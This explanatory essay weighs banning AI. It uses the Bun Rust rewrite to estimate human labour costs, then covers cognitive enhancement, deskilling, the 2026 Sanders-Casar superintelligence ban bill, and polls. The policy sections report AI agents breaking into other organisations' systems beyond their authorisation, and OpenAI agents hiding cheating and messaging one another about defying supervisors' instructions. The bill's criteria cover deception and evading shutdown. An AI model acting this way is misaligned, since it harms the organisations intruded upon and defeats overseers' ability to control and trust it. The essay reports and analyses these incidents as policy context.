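Programming is a good test of a ban on language models because its output is easy to count. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a large program that developers use to run JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose model did the translating, so he has an interest in the result.

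The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and translating it took 11 days in all. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of the model translated each file, two more looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They then fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling, and kept working until the program passed all its existing tests.

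How many programmers would it take to do the same thing in the same time? If each translates 300 lines a day, the job takes 1,785 person-days, or about 162 people for 11 days. The figure of 300 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Lines per person per day | Person-days | Programmers needed for 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,710 | 974 |
| 100 | 5,355 | 487 |
| 300 | 1,785 | 162 |
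| 714 | 750 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 535 | 49 |

The row for 714 lines a day comes from Sumner's guess that three engineers who knew the program well would need about a year, or roughly 750 working days between them. Programmers writing something new usually finish far fewer lines a day, but a translator doesn't have to design anything.

The sum leaves out several things that would raise the number of people:

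- It counts the lines of the old program. The translation added about a million lines, and counting those instead would raise the 162 to about 306.
- It assumes that nobody takes a weekend off. The 11 days included nine weekdays, which makes it 198 people.
- It ignores review. If two people checked each piece of work and each took a quarter as long as the translator, the 162 would become 243.
- It treats people as interchangeable. Three engineers form three pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 162 form 13,041.

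The last item is probably the most serious, since nobody could find 162 people who already knew the program, and teaching that many would take longer than 11 days. The copies of the model also interfered with each other. About two minutes into the full run, some began using commands that could undo the others' work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. But he could correct every copy by changing one set of instructions.

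The machines' advantage in price was much smaller than their advantage in speed. Sumner estimates that they cost about $165,000 at the rates Anthropic charges customers, not counting his own time. If a programmer costs $600 a day, 1,785 person-days would cost about $1.07 million, or six and a half times as much as the machines. Sumner's own estimate of three engineers working for a year comes to $450,000 at the same rate, less than three times the machines' cost. A company that could wait a year could therefore afford to use people instead.

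The job might also go undone. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time. A ban would presumably also leave undone much of the other work that people now give to AI because it is cheap, so an estimate of how many people could replace the machines overstates how many anyone would hire.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, disputes the quality of the result, calling it a million lines of unreviewed code. Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned, and was on bad terms with Sumner. Kelley asks why anyone should trust tests to catch the machines' mistakes when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the original. He also thinks the ordinary way to get rid of bugs is to have engineers fix them.

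Sumner had already addressed part of this. He says he read a lot of the code himself. He reports that the translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and that the new version fixes 128 old ones. The new version also works well enough to use. Willison (2026), a programmer who examined Anthropic's coding tool, found that it already contained the Rust version and was running on millions of devices. Kelley's question is still fair, because a test finds only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

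The job suited machines unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and more than a million automatic checks tested whether it did. The estimate is a poor guide to how many people it would take to replace a model that advises a patient or designs a new program, because nobody has a list of right answers for those tasks.

### What training can do for memory and arithmetic

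Another way to replace machines is to make each person better at the work, as Herbert imagined with his mentats. Memory responds well to training. *Mnemonic training reshapes brain networks to support superior memory* (Dresler, Shirer and colleagues, 2017) compared champion memorisers with ordinary people, then tried to teach ordinary people the champions' technique. In this technique, the method of loci, people imagine each item at a landmark along a route they know well.

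The researchers divided 51 people with no such training into three groups. The first practised the method of loci, the second practised holding several things in mind at once, and the third did nothing. Before training, the first group recalled an average of 26 words from a list of 72. After 40 daily half-hour sessions they recalled 62, according to Everything Zoomer's *Total Recall* (2018), and they did nearly as well four months later without further practice. The other two groups showed no such gain.

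Twenty hours of practice more than doubled what people could remember from a list. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025) combined results from other experiments with adults and found that the method had a large advantage over simple repetition (0.88 standard deviations), but rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

The gain from memory training carries over to few other abilities. Shirer, one of the lead researchers, says in Goldman (2017), *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*, that memory champions lose their car keys as often as anyone else. In another experiment, *Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects*, people who trained with the method of loci also improved at repeating strings of digits, but not at noticing changes in what they saw. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning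 to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into pictures improved their short-term memory, with little benefit elsewhere. Even the widest ban would leave people with paper, which holds 72 words perfectly without any practice and is better than a trained memory for most purposes.

Arithmetic is closer to what computers do. Users of a mental abacus calculate by imagining the beads moving, and the best can rival someone using an electronic calculator. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, tested whether ordinary pupils could learn this at a school for poor families in Vadodara, India. They randomly assigned 204 children aged five to seven to three hours a week of either abacus lessons or additional ordinary mathematics.

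After three years the abacus group was ahead in arithmetic by 0.60 standard deviations, which would put the average abacus pupil above about 73% of pupils in the other group. Its leads on two standardised mathematics tests were only 0.24 and 0.13 standard deviations. It showed no lasting gain in reasoning, mental rotation or spatial memory. The abacus group had started out somewhat better at arithmetic by chance, despite random assignment. The researchers allowed for this in their analysis but still advise caution about the size of the effect.

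The gains went mainly to children who already had a fairly good memory for where things are, while the rest did about as well as they would have with ordinary lessons. A shorter trial in an American school, reported by Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues in *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction*, found no significant advantage in calculation after one year, and the younger children struggled to learn the technique at all.

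Petrova (2026), in *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills*, reports a newer study in which abacus pupils had better arithmetic and attention than their peers. This is only an association, and attentive children may be more likely to stick with an abacus. Whether the training improves these skills hardly matters for replacing machines. An abacus expert can keep up with a calculator only because someone has to press the calculator's keys, and a computer running a program doesn't have that delay.

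### Schooling and trained forecasters

School is the one kind of training that seems to raise scores on many different tests. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds between one and five IQ points. They found gains in every broad ability they looked at, and these lasted throughout life.

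People who stay in school longer may have been cleverer to begin with, so the studies needed some way to separate cause from effect. The three methods gave quite different answers:

| Method | Gain per year of education |
|---|---|
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.23 points |
| Compare people before and after a law made them stay in school longer | 2.06 points |
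| Compare people who had similar test scores earlier in life | 1.20 points |

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* disputes the lowest estimate, which mostly concerns higher education. IQ tests are imperfect, so two people with the same early score may still differ in ability. If the one with higher ability is more likely to go to university, some of that original difference will look like a benefit of going.

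The evidence for compulsory schooling is stronger. Norway raised minimum schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different places, and later tested young men for military service. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* cites an estimate, based on these records, that each extra year of school raised IQ by 3.7 points. The paper also tests whether school improves general intelligence or separate skills, and its results favour separate skills. Those gains would still be useful, since most jobs need several skills.

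Most rich countries already have the largest of these gains, because nearly all their children go to school. If each further year of school added two points, adding 15 would take more than seven years, even if the benefit didn't shrink. People would work for that many fewer years, at a time when a ban had increased the need for workers.

Forecasting is closer to the advice people now ask AI for. From 2011 to 2015 the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a tournament sponsored by American intelligence. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. The researchers randomly assigned some to take a training course of about an hour and some to work in teams. Training made forecasts roughly 10% more accurate, and teamwork helped too. The researchers then put the top 2% of forecasters in teams,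 which did better still.

This is probably the most promising result for anyone who wants trained people to replace machines, because the forecasters applied what they had learned to new questions on many subjects. But all the questions had clear answers, most of which arrived within about a year, so people could learn from their scores. Nobody knows whether the training helps with a question like what a new technology will do in 50 years. Much of the teams' success also came from finding talented people, who are in limited supply.

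### Raising intelligence biologically

Training mostly makes people better at what they practise. To raise ability in general, some people propose changing the brain itself, or choosing which children to have.

Embryo selection is the nearest to practical use, and some American companies already offer it. A couple has several embryos made by IVF, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a polygenic score (a sum of the small effects of many genetic variants) predicts which would become the most intelligent child. A rough formula for the expected gain over an embryo chosen at random is

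gain in IQ points = 15 × *E* × √(*R*²/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *E* is how many standard deviations above the embryos' average the best one is likely to be. *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts, and dividing by two accounts for siblings being more alike than strangers.

A good score predicts about 12% of the differences. With ten embryos, *E* is 1.54, so the expected gain is 5.7 points. With five, the expected gain is 4.3 points. Even if a couple could choose from a million embryos, the gain would be only about 18 points.

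These figures are optimistic. A score can reflect the home parents provide as well as the genes they pass on, and the home's effects don't help in choosing between siblings. If the score predicted only half as much within families, the gain from ten embryos would fall to four points. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied. Many embryos do not lead to a birth.

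In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence, but neither lessens nor widens the impacts*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that two years of school affected their intelligence more than differences in a polygenic score had since birth.

Laboratories could in principle make larger genetic changes by editing hundreds of variants in a cell, or by selecting over many rounds before making an embryo. Supporters calculate that this could add about 50 points. Scientists would first have to learn to reset the chemical marks that control genes, so that such a cell could grow into a healthy baby. The calculation assumes that variants that each add a fraction of a point in ordinary people would keep adding up far beyond the observed range.

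Any method that starts with an embryo takes a generation. A child conceived in 2027 would be 25 in about 2053 and would then need several years of experience. Such methods would not help an employer that loses its language models next year.

Methods for enhancing adults would be faster if they worked. Gene editing would have to reach a large share of the brain's cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so even supporters expect less from it. Brain implants currently make fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large improvement in thinking might need more than a million. Electrodes also tend to kill the cells around them, and nobody knows what signals to send through the connections. A ban on all computing would also outlaw any implant that linked a brain to a computer.

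### Enhanced people to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and others who want enhancement mostly want it as a way to eventually build a superintelligence safely, rather than as a replacement for machines. They want a small number of people clever enough to solve alignment first. Yudkowsky thinks present researchers are not up to the job and can't reliably tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Relying on a bad solution would be fatal if the first attempt has to succeed.

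Some advocates aim for people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the average. On a normal bell curve, that is about one person in 800 billion, so probably nobody alive qualifies. Replacing today's machines instead requires a great many people who are good enough at ordinary work, such as answering the world's customer-service calls, which a few geniuses couldn't handle. Greater numbers don't necessarily replace exceptional ability either, since a group of 162 competent programmers might not have one great idea.

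The plan also depends on a ban lasting decades, because the children would need that long to grow up. That length is within the range Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty. But the ban would be a pause with an unusual condition for ending it, and an abolitionist who objects to obedient machines would not want the enhanced people to succeed.

Very clever people might not be safe. They would start with human brains and human childhoods, so their values would probably be much closer to other people's than a machine's. But nobody has seen what happens to human values at that level of ability. They might also disagree about AI, as clever people do now, and some might prefer to build it.

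### Objections to enhancement

An embryo can't consent to an experiment on its mind. Parents make many choices for children without their consent, including where they go to school, but a child who dislikes a school can leave it. Mistakes in gene editing could also pass to later generations. Selecting among a couple's own embryos is less risky, since any of them could have been born anyway. But a variant that raises intelligence might also raise the risk of some illness.

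Enhancement could widen the gap between rich and poor. If only wealthy families could afford it, their advantages would become partly biological, and the result might resemble the domination by a few that Herbert's characters banned machines to escape. Governments could pay for everyone's enhancement, but they would then have to decide which traits to fund. That reminds many people of twentieth-century eugenics, even if no parent is forced to take part.

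Children created to solve alignment, or to do the work of banned machines, might prefer to be musicians. A decent society would have to let them, so it couldn't count on their labour.

Several opponents of thinking machines would reject redesigned humans as a substitute. Joy's list of dangerous technologies included genetic engineering, and McKibben thought enhancing children would take away their freedom. Anyone who wants to stop AI in order to keep human life roughly as it is can't consistently replace it with redesigned humans. This inconsistency doesn't arise for people who want a ban only to prevent extinction.

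### Skills that fade

All of these estimates assume that people can still do the work, which may become less true the longer they rely on machines. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

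If a decline in the doctors' skill caused the whole difference, they were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the later patients may have been healthier in some way the analysis missed. The doctors were also busier. But they were experienced, and their apparent decline took only months, so the result is worrying even though it is preliminary.

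Beginners may never learn the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot got 48% more of the practice problems right, but then did 17% worse than their classmates in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the effect seems to depend on how people use the machine. A profession could also maintain its skills by doing some of its work without machines.

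If new workers don't learn to do their jobs without AI, stopping its use will get harder each year. Suppose a career lasts 40 years and nobody who starts after today learns to work without AI. After ten years, a quarter of the people who can work without it will have retired, and after twenty years, half will have. If a specialist takes ten years to train, a ban in the twentieth year would leave the profession short of people for at least another decade, with half as many teachers to train new ones.

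Software has a similar problem. Sumner says that anyone who understood the old Bun can understand the new one, because the machines translated it almost line by line. A program that AI writes from scratch has no older version written by a person, and after a ban somebody would have to maintain code that no human has ever fully understood.

Sotala and Yampolskiy warned, much as Butler's Erewhonian had, that growing reliance on AGIs would make them ever harder to replace, even if they stopped obeying people. A ban on superintelligence that comes early enough avoids this problem because nobody would depend on it yet. A wider ban, or one that comes after people have handed over their work to something close to superintelligence, would need a plan for retraining people to do that work before the ban took effect. Until they were ready, governments would have to choose between keeping a machine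 they considered dangerous and going without the work it did.

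## Pacing or prohibition: the bills of 2026 and the answers to them

Governments would avoid that choice if they banned superintelligence before anyone depended on it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a ban in September 2026, citing that summer's security incidents as a reason. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then acknowledged that they had also accessed four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access.

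Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and sent one another messages acknowledging that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. People who warned about losing control of AI had relied mostly on thought experiments and laboratory tests, but now they could point to real companies that AI systems had broken into. Someone could reasonably conclude from these incidents either that developers need to slow down and test more carefully, or that they should not be building these machines at all.

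### Slowing down without stopping

The heads of the leading companies mostly drew the first conclusion, and some had been moving towards it before the summer. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too. Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same, and called for a slower pace in an essay that September.

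Pacing controls when superintelligence arrives but assumes that it will. Suppose, for illustration, that developers working at full speed would build a superintelligence in four years, and that pacing would double this to eight. If researchers need six years to solve alignment, pacing gives them enough time. If they need 20, developers would have to work at a fifth of full speed. If alignment is impossible, slowing down would not be enough. A prohibition would work in all three cases for as long as it held, but it would be harder to agree on, and in the first case it might delay a safe machine by decades.

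Companies that offer to slow down if others do also leave open who will go first. Each can sincerely want a slower pace and still continue at full speed while it waits for the rest. A law solves this problem within one country, since it binds every company there at once. Casar told reporters that no other industry sets its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

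Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where a sensible driver brakes instead of easing off the accelerator. The comparison is fair if nobody will ever find a way to make AI safe. Supporters of pacing hope that slower development will leave time to find one.

### What the bill would forbid

Sanders had first tried to restrict the hardware. In March he introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI objects to this approach in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* because companies could build abroad or improve their algorithms to get more out of the chips they have. ControlAI wants governments to forbid superintelligence itself.

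Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, permanently ban superintelligence, and freeze work on the most advanced systems until the department is ready to regulate them.

The definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned AGI as well. The press release for the bill as introduced, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes superintelligence as AI that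 exceeds human performance across most domains.

The new wording seems to allow a machine that only matches human performance. But if the machine did work of the same quality as a person's 50 times as fast, a court could easily decide that it exceeded human performance and was therefore illegal.

Neither document specifies which humans the machine has to beat, and Aguirre objected to the phrase "human-level" for the same reason. A system tested in 100 domains might beat a typical person in 70 of them but the best specialist in only 20. A regulator would classify it as a superintelligence if the standard were a typical person, but not if it were the best specialist.

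The other half of the definition covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Casar worries about the wrong people using such a system as well as the system acting by itself, so this half also addresses Herbert's fear of domination by a few. Inspectors could not safely test whether a machine can overthrow a government by letting it try, so they would have to look for warning signs.

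The bill lists what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and bans systems that have them. According to Roll Call, they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input, as Good predicted. Casar called the bill's restriction on self-improvement critical, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

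This clause could affect people sooner than the ban on superintelligence. The models that broke into Hugging Face had already carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, and researchers have caught ordinary chatbots deceiving people in safety tests. Read literally, the clause would ban products that millions of people use. The sponsors' summary, however, suggests that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and leave the rest of the system intact.

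But removing a capability is difficult. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the capability in place, and users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals. Casar's promise that nobody would take away ChatGPT therefore depends on how strictly the department interprets this part of the law.

### The freeze at 10^25 operations

The temporary freeze would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the freeze nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any not yet released. The public could presumably keep using systems already available, but a company that found a dangerous fault in one of them might not be allowed to fix it by retraining the model.

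Many companies can reach the threshold. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twice that much computing. A modern AI chip can sustain very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would do 10^25 operations in

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million, which is little for a large technology company. The freeze would therefore affect many more developers than the few that are closest to superintelligence.

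A fixed threshold also catches less as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 3 × 10^23 in five years, far below the threshold. The bill therefore has the head of the department adjust the threshold annually. This is more flexible than the Erewhonians' 271-year rule, but it gives companies a reason to lobby one official every year.

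*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the freeze would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. For AI short of superintelligence, the bill would therefore create something close to pacing, except that the government would set the pace.

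This condition doesn't depend on whether anyone has solved alignment. The department could be fully staffed without its staff knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a much harder test, scientific consensus on safety, but applies it to superintelligence, which the bill would ban regardless of what scientists thought.

Congress can set up a department quickly. It created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department took over most of its agencies the following March. But those agencies already had staff, while an AI department would have to hire many of its experts away from the companies it would regulate.

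The president would appoint the head of the new department, so the length of the freeze would depend on who was president. A president could comply with the law's wording and still defeat its purpose. One who disliked the law could end the freeze within months by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, and one who wanted to stop AI altogether could prolong the freeze by leaving some posts empty.

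### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the prison terms are aimed at certain company decision-makers and at individuals outside companies. Employees who make no such decisions could instead be barred from the industry for ten years. The government could dissolve a company that broke the law and seize its assets, which the bill's supporters call the corporate death penalty.

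The word "recklessly" matters because developers often don't know in advance what a system will be able to do. In American criminal law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it. A manager who trained a much larger model after colleagues warned that it might be superintelligent could be guilty, even if nobody intended that result. A manager whose small model turned out to be surprisingly capable would probably not be guilty. The rule gives staff a reason to put their warnings in writing, but it also gives managers a reason not to ask for them.

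Harsh penalties can't deter anyone who expects the machine to put them beyond the law, and no court could punish a company after its machine had overthrown the government. So the ban would have to rely on inspection during development. The department would monitor advanced systems at every stage and could order a developer to disconnect one from the internet, change it or disable it.

The bill also makes the department responsible for destroying any superintelligence that exists, so this part of it is abolition in the full sense. The clause would be useful if inspectors found a borderline machine early. But deleting a company's copy would achieve little if someone had already stolen another, and a machine that was clearly superintelligent might be hard to delete.

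### The answers from opponents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank for science and technology policy, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families.

Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, and much specialised research would fall below the freeze's threshold. ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train in 2024, a tenth of that threshold. But scientists also use general-purpose models, and the freeze would stop developers from improving the largest of these. If the freeze lasted six months, the loss would probably be modest. The loss from the permanent ban could be far greater, if superintelligence would be safe and could do what Bostrom hopes.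 ITIF's objection is therefore strongest against the permanent ban, the part of the bill that would affect people least today.

The Trump administration's main objection is that the United States is in a race. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that America was far ahead of China, and that he intended to keep that lead. He told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and he opposes what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI.

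Trump may not have been talking about the machines the bill would ban. He had decided to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. His remarks are clear evidence that he opposes restrictions on AI in general, but weak evidence that he has considered and rejected a ban on machines far cleverer than people.

Trump's argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If nobody can align a superintelligence, the country that builds one first loses along with everyone else. In Grace's game, too, racing stopped being worthwhile once the risk of disaster was high enough. Someone who thinks the risk is small can accept Trump's argument without any confusion about words.

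Trump's administration relies on voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a June order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, and that Trump planned to appoint an official to lead AI policy. The Standard adds that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences for new models, though it includes some national security measures. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would be mandatory licences.

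Some who want a ban, such as ControlAI, also worry about China. ControlAI called the proposed halt on American data centres "unilateral disarmament" and noted that Chinese companies such as Alibaba openly aim to build superintelligence. A ban that binds only American companies has the same weakness. If the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a one-year freeze would erase the American lead halfway through.

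The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls, which could slow Chinese companies by denying them chips. The freeze would start without waiting for those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory halt at home without a deal abroad. Stopping first may help a country persuade others that it is serious, but it leaves the country with less to offer in exchange for their stopping. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence.

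Some people who want tighter control of AI declined to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the United States and China. Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, which would allow AI development to continue.

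### The prospects in Washington and London

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, said that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

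Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are three separate demands. Congress could create a regulator without freezing anything, or ban superintelligence without creating a department. Ten House members from both parties had already asked for faster action on less sweeping bills, which seem more likely to pass than a permanent ban.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their supporters will have to introduce them again. Winning both chambers doesn't by itself give the Democrats enough votes to enact the bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and if Trump vetoed this one, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. Without many Republican votes, it is very unlikely to become law before his term ends in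 January 2029, which may be too late if the faster forecasts of AI progress are right.

A large accident could change this. Sanders said AI might cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. If such a catastrophe happened, Congress would have a draft law ready, which is the kind of preparation Cappelen and colleagues recommend.

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that a British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel also sought a ban. More than 70 lawmakers had written in support of a ban, and the government had told them it was not the right approach. If they all sit at Westminster, they make up about one in twenty members of the two houses. The government largely controls the House of Commons timetable, so a bill it opposes rarely gets far.

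A British ban could still have some effect beyond Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But its American parent company could move DeepMind's work to another country, and a government that wants AI investment would worry about this long before it happened.

### Stopping in the companies' own rules

Sanders's office pointed out that the companies have sometimes said they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards.

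AI companies' commitments to stop development have usually been narrow. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. OpenAI would then give up its own project, but somebody would still build AGI. Meta went further in one respect in its February 2025 framework, where it said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

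OpenAI weakened its terms in April 2025, when a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, said the company might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI from losing business for being careful, but it also means the least careful developer could lower the standard for the others.

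Under all of these documents, the company decides whether the condition has been met, and none of them permanently rules out building superintelligence. The bill would take the decision away from the companies, both for the machines it bans and for those it licenses.

Some employees have gone further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety department, backed the bill because he thought superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

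In 2022 Grace found something close to a taboo on this subject, and Byrnes expected campaigners to make enemies in the companies. Staff at two of those companies have now publicly asked Congress to outlaw what their employers may be on the way to building. This is a real change, though the signatories are not a random sample of their colleagues and could be a small minority.

### What people say when asked about stopping

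Polls give a better idea of how common these views are, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In April 2023, soon after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the polling company YouGov tried several wordings of its questions on American adults. The research group Rethink Priorities then ran a survey. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign for restrictions on AI, have commissioned polls. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals.

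| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | American adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58 to 61% in favour, 19 to 23% against |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | About 2,400 American adults | A pause on AI research, in more neutral wording | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | About 1,000 American voters | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% for slowing, 8% for speeding up |
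| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The speed of progress that would make them most optimistic | 35% slower, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never |

Rethink Priorities thought it might have found less support than YouGov because its wording was more neutral. With about 2,400 people, random sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A majority supported a pause in both polls, which suggests that the wording was not the only reason for the support.

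The AI Policy Institute got a larger majority with an easier question. Slowing down can mean anything from an extra month of testing to a delay of 30 years, so people who disagree about nearly everything can choose it. They also give up nothing by choosing it. Support would probably be lower if the poll mentioned a possible delay to cancer treatments or a Chinese lead, and higher if it began with the Hugging Face break-in.

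Researchers were much more divided than the public. AI Impacts told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that only careful developers would slow down. Even so, slightly more of them wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress. Stopping wasn't an option in the survey, and only about 5% chose "much slower", the closest answer to it. But the survey was done in 2023, well before AI agents had broken into anybody's systems.

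Votes can mislead in the same way as polls. Landes reports that Americans voted on about 45 local data centre measures in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre might not object to a company building superintelligence elsewhere.

The Future of Life Institute's question comes closest to the subject of the bill, but its 64% combines people who want a conditional ban, lifted once superhuman AI is proven safe, with people who want permanent abolition. A pollster could separate the two groups by asking whether the ban should stay even if nearly all scientists agreed that the machines were safe.
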